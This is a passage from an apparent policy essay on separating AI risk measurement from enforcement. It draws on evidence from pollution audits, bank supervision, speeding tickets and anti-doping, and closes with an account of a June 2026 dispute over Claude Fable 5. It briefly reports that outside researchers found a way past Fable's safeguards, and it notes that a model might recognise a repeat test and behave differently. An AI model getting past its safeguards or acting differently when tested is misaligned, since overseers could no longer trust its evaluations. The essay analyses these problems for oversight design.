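Evaluators can also watch a company at different times. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compared a single monitor that inspects a company before and after an accident with separate monitors for each stage. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. For instance, if the difficulty of hiding a payment grows with its square, one payment of 10 creates 100 units of difficulty, while two payments of 5 create 50 in total. A single monitor with a long relationship with the company can therefore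 spread its bribes over many occasions. A separate monitor who takes over after the accident makes that harder and may also uncover the earlier deal.

This is a reason for someone other than the pre-release evaluator to investigate AI incidents. If an agent built on Heron broke into a hospital's computers, the team that had cleared Heron a month earlier might prefer to blame the hospital. Hiriart and colleagues give the example of Canada, where the transport department set aviation safety standards, licensed crews, ran airports and investigated accidents until worries about its independence led the government to create a separate accident board.

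### When regulators are lenient or keep secrets

Bank supervision is a closer match to the choice between combined and separated bodies, because governments have tried both. The functions involved are examining banks, closing failing ones, insuring deposits, and acting as lender of last resort, which means making emergency loans to banks that run short of cash. *Allocating bank regulatory powers* (Kahn and Santos, 2005) studies who should hold these powers. The 2001 working-paper version finds that a single regulator leads to too little bank monitoring and may show too much forbearance, letting weak banks stay open when they should close.

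*Systemic Risk and Optimal Regulatory Architecture*, by Espinosa-Vega, Kahn and colleagues, found that a single regulator is generally less lenient than separate ones, except when a bank needs a lot of emergency cash. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why.

A bank owes depositors $100 million, which the government has insured. If a regulator closes the bank today, its assets will sell for $60 million. If the bank stays open, it will either survive with no loss to anyone or fail later with nothing left. The regulator also counts the embarrassment of any failure as a further loss of $20 million. Let u be the chance that the bank survives.

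A single regulator covers the deposits and makes the emergency loan, so it bears the whole loss. It keeps the bank open when

(1 − u) × (100 + 20) < 40 + 20,

which means when u is above 50%. A separate lender stands to lose only its own loan, L, and the embarrassment. It lends when

(1 − u) × (L + 20) < 20.

| Who decides | Keeps the bank open if its chance of survival is above |
|---|---|
| A single regulator that felt no embarrassment | 60% |
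| A single regulator | 50% |
| A separate lender making a $10 million loan | 33% |
| A separate lender making a $60 million loan | 75% |

Embarrassment makes the single regulator too lenient. The separate lender is even more lenient when its loan is small, because it is risking mostly the deposit insurer's money, but a large loan gives it more to lose and makes it stricter than anyone else. Splitting up a regulator can therefore increase or reduce leniency, depending on which losses each part bears.

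An AI authority would feel something like this embarrassment if it had cleared Heron in March and found a serious danger in May. Kahn and Santos suggest giving the deposit insurer the power to close banks and having it insure the emergency loans too, so that the body that can close a bank also pays for waiting too long. That is hard to copy in AI, because none of the authorities proposed so far would pay for the damage a model did. The public would bear the harm from a leaked pathogen recipe.

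Splitting the powers can also stop regulators from sharing information, although people who favour separation often assume that the measurer will pass on what it knows. Kahn and Santos (2006), in *Who Should Act as Lender of Last Resort?*, showed that the disagreements that lead regulators to make different choices also give them a reason to withhold information from each other.

Suppose an evaluator relies on Larkfield's goodwill for access to its next model and wants the enforcer to act only if the probability of a crossing is above 0.5, but the enforcer will act above 0.2. If a test gives 0.1 or 0.7, both bodies want the same response, so the evaluator has no reason to withhold the result. If the test gives 0.3, the enforcer would act and the evaluator would prefer that it didn't. The evaluator therefore has a reason to withhold results between 0.2 and 0.5, because they would change the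 enforcer's decision in a way the evaluator doesn't want.

If a law required the evaluator to hand over everything it learned, the evaluator might choose to learn less. Espinosa-Vega and colleagues found that when separate regulators must share whatever they learn, they have less incentive to gather information than a single regulator does. The evaluator in this example could run a shorter test or put off testing the most sensitive skills. To prevent this, a legislature would need to specify what the evaluator must test as well as what it must report.

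The financial crisis of 2007–2009 provided examples of these problems. Santos, in *Who should act as systemic risk regulator?*, cites Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that ran out of cash while three authorities shared responsibility for it. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told an official inquiry in 2010 that it supervised only Citigroup's national banks and their subsidiaries. A significant part of the group's subprime exposure came from other affiliates that other regulators supervised. An AI evaluator that tested only models a company was about to release could similarly miss one that the company was using internally.

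### Who pays the measurer, and who controls the instrument

The best experimental evidence on conflicts of interest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Its most polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. The board can close a plant or cut off its electricity. The auditors can't impose sanctions, so the state had already separated measurement from sanctions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

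Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years, randomly placing about half in a reformed system and leaving the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

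Under the old system, many readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the standard for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the share was 59% in independent measurements. In the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time were more honest in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

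The study doesn't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the plants got most of it as a package. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. The higher fee may also have mattered, since some plants had been paying less than an honest audit would cost. Still, the study is strong evidence that a measurer with no power to sanction can be badly biased if the company it measures is its customer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had that weakness, because developers would have hired their own evaluators.

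Public officials can have a similar conflict of interest even if no company pays them. Local governments in China used to collect air-pollution readings and report them to the central government, which considered air quality when promoting local officials. From 2013, the central government installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different dates, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) uses those dates to make 654 before-and-after comparisons.

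Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no matching rise in pollution, so the earlier readings had been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures.

Some of the 35% may come from honest mistakes with older equipment, and the study can't fully separate these from manipulation. People can also interfere with automatic monitors. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into them to lower the readings, and a court later convicted the officials.

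An AI company could run an agreed test on its own servers, with software that sends each result to the evaluator and the enforcer at the same time. That would make it hard for either body to hide or alter a score afterwards. But someone would still have to choose the tasks, the harness and the reasoning settings, and those choices changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35%.

### When the same person measures and punishes

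Neither study looked at someone who took a measurement and then imposed the penalty. Police officers in Florida do both when they stop a speeding driver. They write a speed on the ticket, and the fine jumps when that speed reaches 10 miles per hour above the limit. In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) analysed about a million speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol.

About a third of the tickets recorded a speed of exactly 9 miles per hour over the limit. Drivers can't control their speed that precisely, and some officers almost never wrote that number, so the cluster came mainly from officers who recorded a speed a few miles per hour below the true one. Officers were more likely to do this for white drivers than for minority drivers. Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of officers discriminated.

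Rounding down a driver's speed puts a false measurement on the record and hides the officer's decision to be lenient, though it may be kind and makes the driver less likely to argue. An official who wanted to help Larkfield could similarly record Heron's score as 59 instead of 63. Anyone who later compared Larkfield's treatment with a competitor's would see only that one model passed and the other didn't. Keeping the measurement and the decision in separate documents, as the Red Book committee wanted, would let the official be lenient openly without changing the score.

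Of the four studies, the Florida one examines the situation closest to a combined body, but its evidence on separation is indirect because it didn't compare the officers with a system in which a camera measured the speed and someone else decided on the fine. The researchers also had no independent record of each driver's true speed, so they inferred the size of the discounts partly from tickets written by officers who gave none. A roadside officer has much more freedom to change a number than a team whose tests leave computer logs.

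Some related evidence comes from bank supervision. Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many state-chartered banks, and each can both rate a bank and take action against it. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the same banks under each supervisor. Under federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks. States varied in leniency, and the more lenient ones had higher rates of bank failure. Industry influence and differences in supervisory staff explained part of the variation in leniency.

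All these supervisors combined both functions, yet some were much stricter than others, so combining them doesn't produce a fixed amount of bias. The study also suggests a practical idea for AI oversight. If two authorities took turns testing a developer's models, comparing their results would show whether one was consistently more lenient.

### What an enforcer's own judgement is worth

Taking discretion away from the people who measure can make enforcement worse. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the same pollution board in Gujarat, this time studying its own inspectors. They roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants, rather than sending the extra inspections to the plants officials suspected most. The board kept its usual freedom over follow-up visits and penalties.

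The extra inspections uncovered more violations, but the plants that were inspected more often became only slightly more likely to comply. The board generally saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found fewer of these than visits chosen by officials.

The researchers then built a statistical model of how the board chose its targets. In this model, half of all plants would get less than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. An inspection the board chose reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one. But the board had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have helped it choose even better targets.

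The estimate of three times as much comes from this statistical model as well as the experiment, so it depends on assumptions about how plants respond to the threat of a penalty. It is also an average for one regulator, and a captured board could use the same freedom to avoid inspecting plants it favors.

This is evidence for letting experienced people decide where to look, and a combined body has some advantage because its inspectors learn which evidence leads to a penalty. But a separate measurer could do the same if the law gave it a broad mandate and the enforcer told it what happened to its earlier reports. Similarly, the 2013 and 2018 results are compatible because an authority can fix how evaluators score a test, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their work, while still letting them investigate strange results that the rules don't cover.

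### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of these studies tested an AI regulator, and the settings differ in ways that affect both the bias and the remedy.

| Setting | Who measured | Who could sanction | How researchers checked the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits in Gujarat | Private auditors | The state pollution board | Repeat measurements at the same plants |
| Inspections in Gujarat | The state pollution board | The same board | An independent pollution survey |
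| Air monitoring in China | Local officials, then automatic monitors | The central government, through promotions | Satellite data |
| Speeding in Florida | A police officer | The same officer | Comparison with officers who gave no discounts |
| Frontier AI | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Another evaluator can repeat the test, but nobody can safely observe the harm |

In Gujarat, a technician could measure the same chimney again and show that an auditor had lied. A second evaluator could likewise catch an altered score by rerunning Heron's biology exam. But if the first evaluator had chosen an exam that was too easy, rerunning it would produce the same reassuring score. Repeat measurements would therefore do less to keep AI evaluators honest than they did for pollution auditors, particularly while many of the tests are new and experts disagree about what they measure.

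The small number of developers also weakens random assignment. With hundreds of plants, an auditor might never see the same one twice. With six developers and five evaluators, each evaluator would return to a given developer about once every five rounds, and so would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Small numbers also make the reform harder to test. If a government randomly chose three of six developers for a new system, there would be a one in twenty chance that those three had the three most honest reports, even if the system had no effect.

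On the other hand, six developers are easier to watch than hundreds of plants. Much of the Gujarat board's skill went into deciding which plants to visit, whereas an AI evaluator with a reasonable budget could test every frontier model. Its judgement would matter more in choosing which dangers to look for, and it would probably have less experience to rely on. Pollution inspectors see violations all the time, but an AI evaluator may work for years without learning whether a model it cleared could have caused a catastrophe.

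The field evidence also mostly concerns leniency. Auditors, local officials and police officers all recorded numbers that were too low, and none of the four studies found officials inflating a measurement to justify a sanction. This supports worries that an AI authority would overlook a crossed threshold to avoid a conflict. It provides little evidence about whether one would exaggerate a danger to punish a company the president dislikes, because the studies didn't examine settings where officials had much to gain from exaggerating.

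Rare and irreversible harm changes which kind of separation is useful. Laffont uses work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare decisions that need two approvals with decisions that need only one. Suppose two evaluators each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
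|---|---|---|
| Both evaluators must clear the model | 1% | 81% |
| Either evaluator can clear the model | 19% | 99% |

When both kinds of mistake are equally common, as they are here, the stricter rule is better if

(share of dangerous models) × (harm from releasing one) > (share of safe models) × (benefit from releasing one).

If one model in a hundred is dangerous, this holds when the harm from releasing a dangerous model is more than 99 times the benefit of releasing a safe one. That seems plausible for a model that would help someone start a pandemic, but much less so for one that would make ordinary fraud slightly easier. The advantage also shrinks if both evaluators use the same flawed benchmark, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

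The effect reverses if the enforcer can't act without the measurer's report, because a developer can then block a sanction by capturing either body. A legislature that separated the two jobs mainly out of fear of catastrophe could let the enforcer order a short delay on its own evidence, or let the measurer order one itself while the enforcer decided what to do next.

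## How a disputed measurement is checked and decided

A short hold on a release is useful only if someone uses it to check whether the measurement was right. If the evaluators report Heron's score of 63 and Larkfield rejects it, the next step should depend on what Larkfield thinks went wrong.

### Four kinds of dispute

| Kind of dispute | What Larkfield might claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
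| The evaluators ran the test wrongly | Six of the forty volunteers had studied biology, which the protocol forbids | The test records, or another test |
| The test measures the wrong thing | A good score on a written exam doesn't mean that a novice can grow a virus | Experts in laboratory work, and perhaps a study at the bench |
| The official misread the result | A range of 57 to 69 doesn't prove a score above 60 | The decision rule, applied by someone independent of the official |
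| The threshold is wrong | Volunteers with only a search engine score 58, so 60 is too low | The legislature or agency that chose 60 |

People often respond to a disputed score by asking for a retest. That can correct a mistake in how the evaluators ran the test, but not a poor choice of test. Ziosi and colleagues similarly distinguish problems of poor implementation from problems on which scientists have no consensus. A laboratory can't produce that consensus, though it can fix poor implementation in weeks.

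A developer that finds the threshold too strict may delay the decision by months by claiming that the test is flawed. The authority should therefore require the developer to state which error it alleges and how much that error changed the score.

Larkfield shouldn't normally be able to change the threshold during its own case, because its competitors have had to meet the same one. But 60 may be the wrong threshold, so the law could let Larkfield petition for a new one while the old one still applied to Heron.

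### The steps of a challenge

The times below come partly from the EU's AI rules and partly from two World Anti-Doping Agency rulebooks, the *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) and the *2027 International Standard for Results Management*. The rest are rough estimates.

| Step | Time | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of method and evidence | 15 days for an anti-doping laboratory's file | Whether there is a real disagreement |
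| The developer's reply | At least 10 working days in the EU | Factual mistakes |
| A repeat test | About a month for an athlete's second sample, probably longer for a study with volunteers | Errors in running the test, and bad luck |
| An expert panel | 20 days for an opinion on paper, months with hearings | Whether the test measures the danger |
| An interim measure | Hours to impose, then weeks or months in force | Nothing, but it limits harm during the dispute |
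| The final finding | Weeks | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and what follows |
| An appeal | Months or years | Legal errors, unfair procedure and sometimes the facts |

An authority would usually impose an interim measure early and keep it in force during the other steps. Disclosure, reply, repeat test and panel would take about 80 days if done one after another. The 45-day provisional order in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would expire partway through, so the Commerce Department would have to run some steps at the same time or issue its 90-day final order before it had finished checking the measurement.

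Both sides can abuse this process. During disclosure, evaluators who had tried three scoring methods could reveal only the one that put Heron over the threshold. Larkfield could demand every log file and then ask for months to read them. A fixed list of documents would limit both tactics. Larkfield could also leave its best evidence out of its reply to surprise the authority on appeal.

A repeat test is more convincing if someone else runs it. British food law has provided for a referee since 1875. Inspectors divide a suspect sample into three parts and give one to the authority's analyst and one to the trader. If their results conflict, the Government Chemist tests the third. For Heron, the referee should be a laboratory that hasn't worked for Larkfield or helped design the original exam. The main way to abuse retesting is to repeat the test until it gives the desired answer.

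Expert panels can be slow, and officials can overrule them. In 1974, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the sweetener aspartame, and critics objected that it might harm the brain. Doubts about the manufacturer's studies delayed the case, so a board of three outside scientists didn't hold its hearing until 1980. The board concluded that the animal studies hadn't ruled out brain tumours and recommended withholding approval. A new FDA commissioner interpreted the same data differently and approved aspartame in 1981. Both sides in a dispute also have reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

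An interim hold on sales may harm a developer more than the final decision does. If competitors will overtake Heron in four months, a three-month hold would take away most of Larkfield's advantage even if Larkfield wins the dispute. But without a hold, Larkfield could keep selling Heron and would have a strong reason to prolong the dispute. The rules could end the hold if the authority misses a deadline and extend it if Larkfield misses one.

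Delay is the easiest abuse at the last stages. An official who dislikes both possible findings can avoid making one. A developer with a weak case can appeal in the hope that nobody will care about the model by the time a court rules. Under anti-doping rules, a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the appeal body orders otherwise, so an athlete can't escape a ban just by appealing.

### Evidence the developer may not see

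Larkfield can't explain why a question was flawed without seeing it. But if Larkfield sees the question, it could train its next model on the answer, and a leaked biology exam might help an attacker.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured giving the public general conclusions and giving trusted technical bodies the detailed scenarios and numbers. For Heron, the evaluators could publish the score, its range and the scoring method. They could show Larkfield ten of the exam's questions, then retire those ten, and let Larkfield's security-cleared outside expert read the rest. Someone should pick the ten at random, because the evaluators might otherwise show only their best questions.

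British courts have a more extreme arrangement for secret intelligence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person concerned, but usually can't discuss it with that person afterwards. In 2009, the House of Lords held that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates. The government revoked some of the orders rather than disclose more.

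An AI enforcer that relied on a classified benchmark could face the same choice. A legislature could reduce the problem by allowing secret evidence to support a short hold but requiring, for anything more severe, some evidence the developer can see.

### Anti-doping as a complete system

Sport has an unusually complete system for handling disputed measurements. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) contains the latest version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*.

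Testing starts with laboratories that the agency, known as WADA, has accredited or approved. For many banned substances, any reported amount is a violation. Others have a threshold and a higher decision limit that allows for measurement error. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold has been 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine and the decision limit 1,200. A laboratory that measures 1,100 must report a negative result, but it recommends that officials consider the athlete for targeted testing.

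A similar rule for Heron would set the decision limit at about 65. The score of 63 would then count as negative, and Larkfield could release the model while the evaluators arranged more tests. Giving the benefit of the doubt seems fair for an asthma drug but much less sensible for help with pathogens.

If a result is above the decision limit, the laboratory is presumed under the Code to have followed the rules. An athlete can rebut this by showing that the laboratory probably departed from the rules in a way that could reasonably have caused the result. The sports authority must then prove to the hearing panel's "comfortable satisfaction" that the departure didn't cause the result. This standard is higher than the balance of probability but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

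If the six Heron volunteers who had studied biology averaged 75, the other thirty-four averaged only 60.9. Larkfield would then have shown a departure that could have caused the crossing, and the authority probably couldn't prove that it hadn't without another test.

The Code also presumes that approved methods and decision limits are scientifically valid. An athlete who wants to challenge a method or limit must first notify WADA, which can join the case to defend it. This presumption dates from the 2015 version of the Code. In 2013, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the outside tribunal that hears many doping appeals, had lifted a three-year ban on the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu. The panel accepted the growth-hormone test and saw several signs that Veerpalu had used the hormone, but it wasn't convinced that the decision limits were right. An AI authority that chose its guard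 band carelessly could lose a case in the same way.

Anti-doping officials divide each sample into two bottles, A and B, when they collect it. If the A sample is positive, the athlete can have the B sample tested. Under the rules in force since 2021, the same laboratory normally tests both. The second test can reveal contamination or a mix-up, but a flawed method would probably produce the same wrong result twice.

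For the more serious substances, the authority must suspend the athlete as soon as it sends notice of a positive A sample. The suspension ends if the B sample doesn't confirm the result, unless the authority pursues a different charge. The athlete may already have missed a competition by the time the suspension ends. The runner Bernard Lagat missed the 2003 world championships after his A sample tested positive for the blood-boosting hormone EPO, and his B sample then failed to confirm it.

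An athlete who contests the charge gets a hearing before a panel independent of the authority that brought it. The losing side normally has 21 days to appeal. CAS hears the case from the beginning, accepts new evidence and owes no deference to the earlier decision. But it can generally overturn a decision by WADA, which writes the rules, only if that decision was arbitrary.

The new Code also covers cases that an authority wants to drop. In 2021, China's anti-doping agency cleared 23 swimmers who had tested positive, accepting that they had eaten contaminated food. The public learned about it three years later. From January, an authority considering such an exception must consult an independent expert, who should normally give an opinion within 20 days. The authority can reject the advice, but it must issue a written decision that others can appeal. The same rule would be useful for AI, because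 most field evidence on measurers concerns officials and auditors who were too lenient.

The anti-doping system depends on honest laboratories. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, laboratory staff helped Russian officials swap athletes' urine samples through a hole in a wall. Laboratories can store samples for up to ten years, so investigators may catch some cheating later. AI evaluators don't yet have a widely accepted laboratory standard, so it would be premature to presume they had followed one.

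### Testing the same model again

Evaluators can test a model as often as they like, whereas an athlete's sample runs out. Suppose a second group of forty volunteers averages 58 with Heron's help. The B-sample rule would end the case there, even though there is no reason to trust the 58 more than the 63. Combining them gives 60.5, with a plausible range of about 56 to 65, so the result is still uncertain.

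The authority should decide how to combine the results before anyone sees the second result. It should also limit who can ask for more tests. An anti-doping authority that has charged an athlete over a sample needs the athlete's consent or a hearing body's approval to analyse that sample further.

It is harder to be sure that both tests used the same model, because Larkfield might change Heron's weights or filter every week, whereas a urine sample stays in a sealed bottle. The evaluators could keep a secure copy of the version they tested, or a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the files. They would also have to record the filter, the harness and the settings. If Larkfield improves the filter and Heron then passes, the authority can lift the restriction, but the new result doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong.

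Heron might also recognise the second test and behave differently, particularly if Larkfield has trained it on questions from the first. Evaluators can reduce this risk by splitting their questions into two equally difficult sets at the start and keeping one secret. They should also vary the method. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give similar estimates, people can be more confident in the answer. If the estimates differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

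### Who should decide

American workplace safety law separates the enforcer from the judge. The Labor Department, through its Occupational Safety and Health Administration, writes the rules, inspects workplaces, and issues citations and proposed fines. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. An administrative judge then hears the case, and the three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of the department, can review the decision. Under a similar system for AI, one body would measure risk and propose sanctions, and an outside judge would decide disputes. It would be dangerous to copy the rule that an employer contesting a citation in good faith generally doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends.

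This division led to a dispute over whose reading of the rules should prevail. Inspectors found that CF&I, a steel company in Colorado, had given 28 workers loose-fitting respirators, and that some of those workers had breathed more coke-oven fumes than the rules allowed. The department cited CF&I under a rule that required a respirator programme and proposed a $10,000 penalty. The commission threw out the citation because it thought the rule didn't cover poor fit.

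In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously held that when a workplace safety rule is ambiguous, courts should defer to the Labor Department's reading over the review commission's, as long as the department's reading is reasonable. The Court reasoned that the department had written the rule and saw far more cases than the commission. The commission could still find the facts and reject an unreasonable reading.

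If one agency measured AI risk and another enforced the thresholds, the Court's two reasons could favour different agencies. Suppose CAISI wrote the biology exam and the Department of Homeland Security enforced the threshold. CAISI would know what it had meant, while Homeland Security would know more about enforcement. Congress should therefore state which agency's reading prevails. Even that might not fully settle the matter, because *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own rules, and judges now work harder to interpret a rule themselves.

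A separate tribunal also needs enough members to decide cases. The workplace commission needs two. It lost its quorum in April 2023 and had not regained it two years later, when its last member's term ended. A president could stall AI enforcement by leaving the tribunal's seats empty.

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the "science court", in which advocates would argue each side of a technical question and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument but had no stake in it. They would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended an experiment, but the government never adopted the idea.

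Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values neatly, and some thought cross-examination would reward debating skill more than good science. Another difficulty arose in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to examine the health risks of a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether it was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

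AI law could avoid part of this problem by fixing the threshold before a dispute begins. A panel of scientists could then decide whether Heron's exam predicts success in the lab, without deciding how much success is too dangerous. A legal tribunal would be better suited to decide whether the filter counts and which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive.

### How closely courts should look

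American judges usually uphold an agency's technical finding if the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion rationally. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should defer especially to an agency's scientific predictions at the frontiers of knowledge. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but not to their findings of fact. A court could therefore decide for itself whether "capability" in a statute includes the effect of a filter, while accepting the evaluators' score of 63.

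The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under the AI Act, so it can substitute its own view of the right amount. It can annul a Commission decision to impose a restriction or recall, but can't design a replacement. Even then, EU judges check whether the evidence behind a complex assessment is accurate, reliable, consistent and strong enough to support the conclusion, as they have since *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case.

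Such close review can catch bad measurements, but it may take years. In 2009, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over discounts to computer makers. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022, the General Court found errors in the Commission's test of whether the discounts could shut out an equally efficient competitor, and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2024.

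A long review is tolerable for a fine because the government can repay the money with interest. It is much less useful for a delayed release because no court can give Larkfield back the months in which Heron led the market. A quick hearing before a specialist tribunal would probably protect both sides better in a delay case than a thorough review years later. Courts also have more reason to defer to a result if an independent laboratory has confirmed it than if one agency ran the test, judged it and imposed the sanction.

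### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. American drug law puts it on the manufacturer, which has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Workplace safety law puts more of it on the regulator. In 1980, the Supreme Court threw out a stricter limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the Labor Department hadn't shown that exposure at the existing limit posed a significant risk.

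The standard of proof matters as well. Take the earlier 40-task test with a threshold of 50%, and suppose nobody had a prior view of the model:

| Who must prove what | How sure they must be | Scores at which the developer loses | Who wins if the model solves 22? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show a crossing | 95% | 26 or more | The developer |
| The regulator must show a crossing | More than 50% | 21 or more | The regulator |
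| The developer must show no crossing | More than 50% | 20 or more | The regulator |
| The developer must show no crossing | 95% | 15 or more | The regulator |

If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", moving the burden of proof changes the outcome only for a score of exactly 20. If the standard is 95% confidence, moving the burden changes the outcome for every score from 15 to 25, which is the whole guard band. A legislature that assigns the burden but leaves the standard vague may therefore leave the more important choice to a judge.

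Making developers prove safety to a high standard would hold back many acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 40% would be below the threshold, but a 40-task test would clear it less than a third of the time, because it would have to solve 14 or fewer tasks. A 160-task test would clear it about 81% of the time. Larkfield would therefore want a larger and better test. If the regulator had to prove danger, Larkfield would do better with a small test and limited access, because an inconclusive result would let it release the model.

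This is a good reason to put the burden on developers before release, since they control access to the model and know most about it. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk model, which outside evaluators could then challenge. But a reassuring estimate may not be enough, because many current methods cover only some of the ways harm could occur and so tend to understate the total risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates instead.

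Developers can't prove that a model is safe in every possible way, and a hostile regulator could keep thinking of new dangers. The law should therefore require developers to show only that a model is safe from the dangers it names, using tests chosen in advance. If the regulator wants to hold back a model because of some other danger, the regulator should have to produce evidence of it. Fines should depend on conduct, so the regulator should have to prove misconduct before imposing one.

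## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5, under each design

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market because of a disputed test result. No law specified how to check the result, how long the developer had to reply or who had to prove what. The case is a useful test of the three designs, although much of the evidence is still private and many published accounts rely on unnamed sources.

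### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was limited to a small group of trusted organisations. When Fable 5's filters detected a risky request, they sent it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to the Indian Express.

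Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it did not need a threat to cut off that access.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the flaw but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

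At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

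Talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable returned on 1 July with an extra filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the time the filter blocks the method Amazon found, but that it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

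### The disputed facts

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it: a tester whom both the government and Anthropic trusted had found the flaw, and Dario Amodei had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Sacks called this "a reasonable safety request", in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes. Officials and people close to Anthropic gave further details to reporters, including those behind Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two accounts conflict on several points:

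| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | The company never refused to fix anything |
| How much warning did it get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | It had 90 minutes and no details |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew that someone could get past the safeguards and went ahead anyway | Officials had explicitly approved it |
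| What could users reach through the flaw? | The dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work that other public models can do |

The first two rows may be partly compatible. Officials could have spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable without explaining the flaw, while Anthropic's staff argued that it was minor. Officials could have heard that argument as a refusal. A written request that named the flaw and set a deadline would have made conflicting accounts of the phone calls much less likely.

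The government may also have had a reason that it didn't share with the company. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this when the two discussed the flaw. If the suspicion was correct, a better filter on Fable would have done little to stop the group, because it might have been using Mythos itself.

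### How serious a flaw has to be

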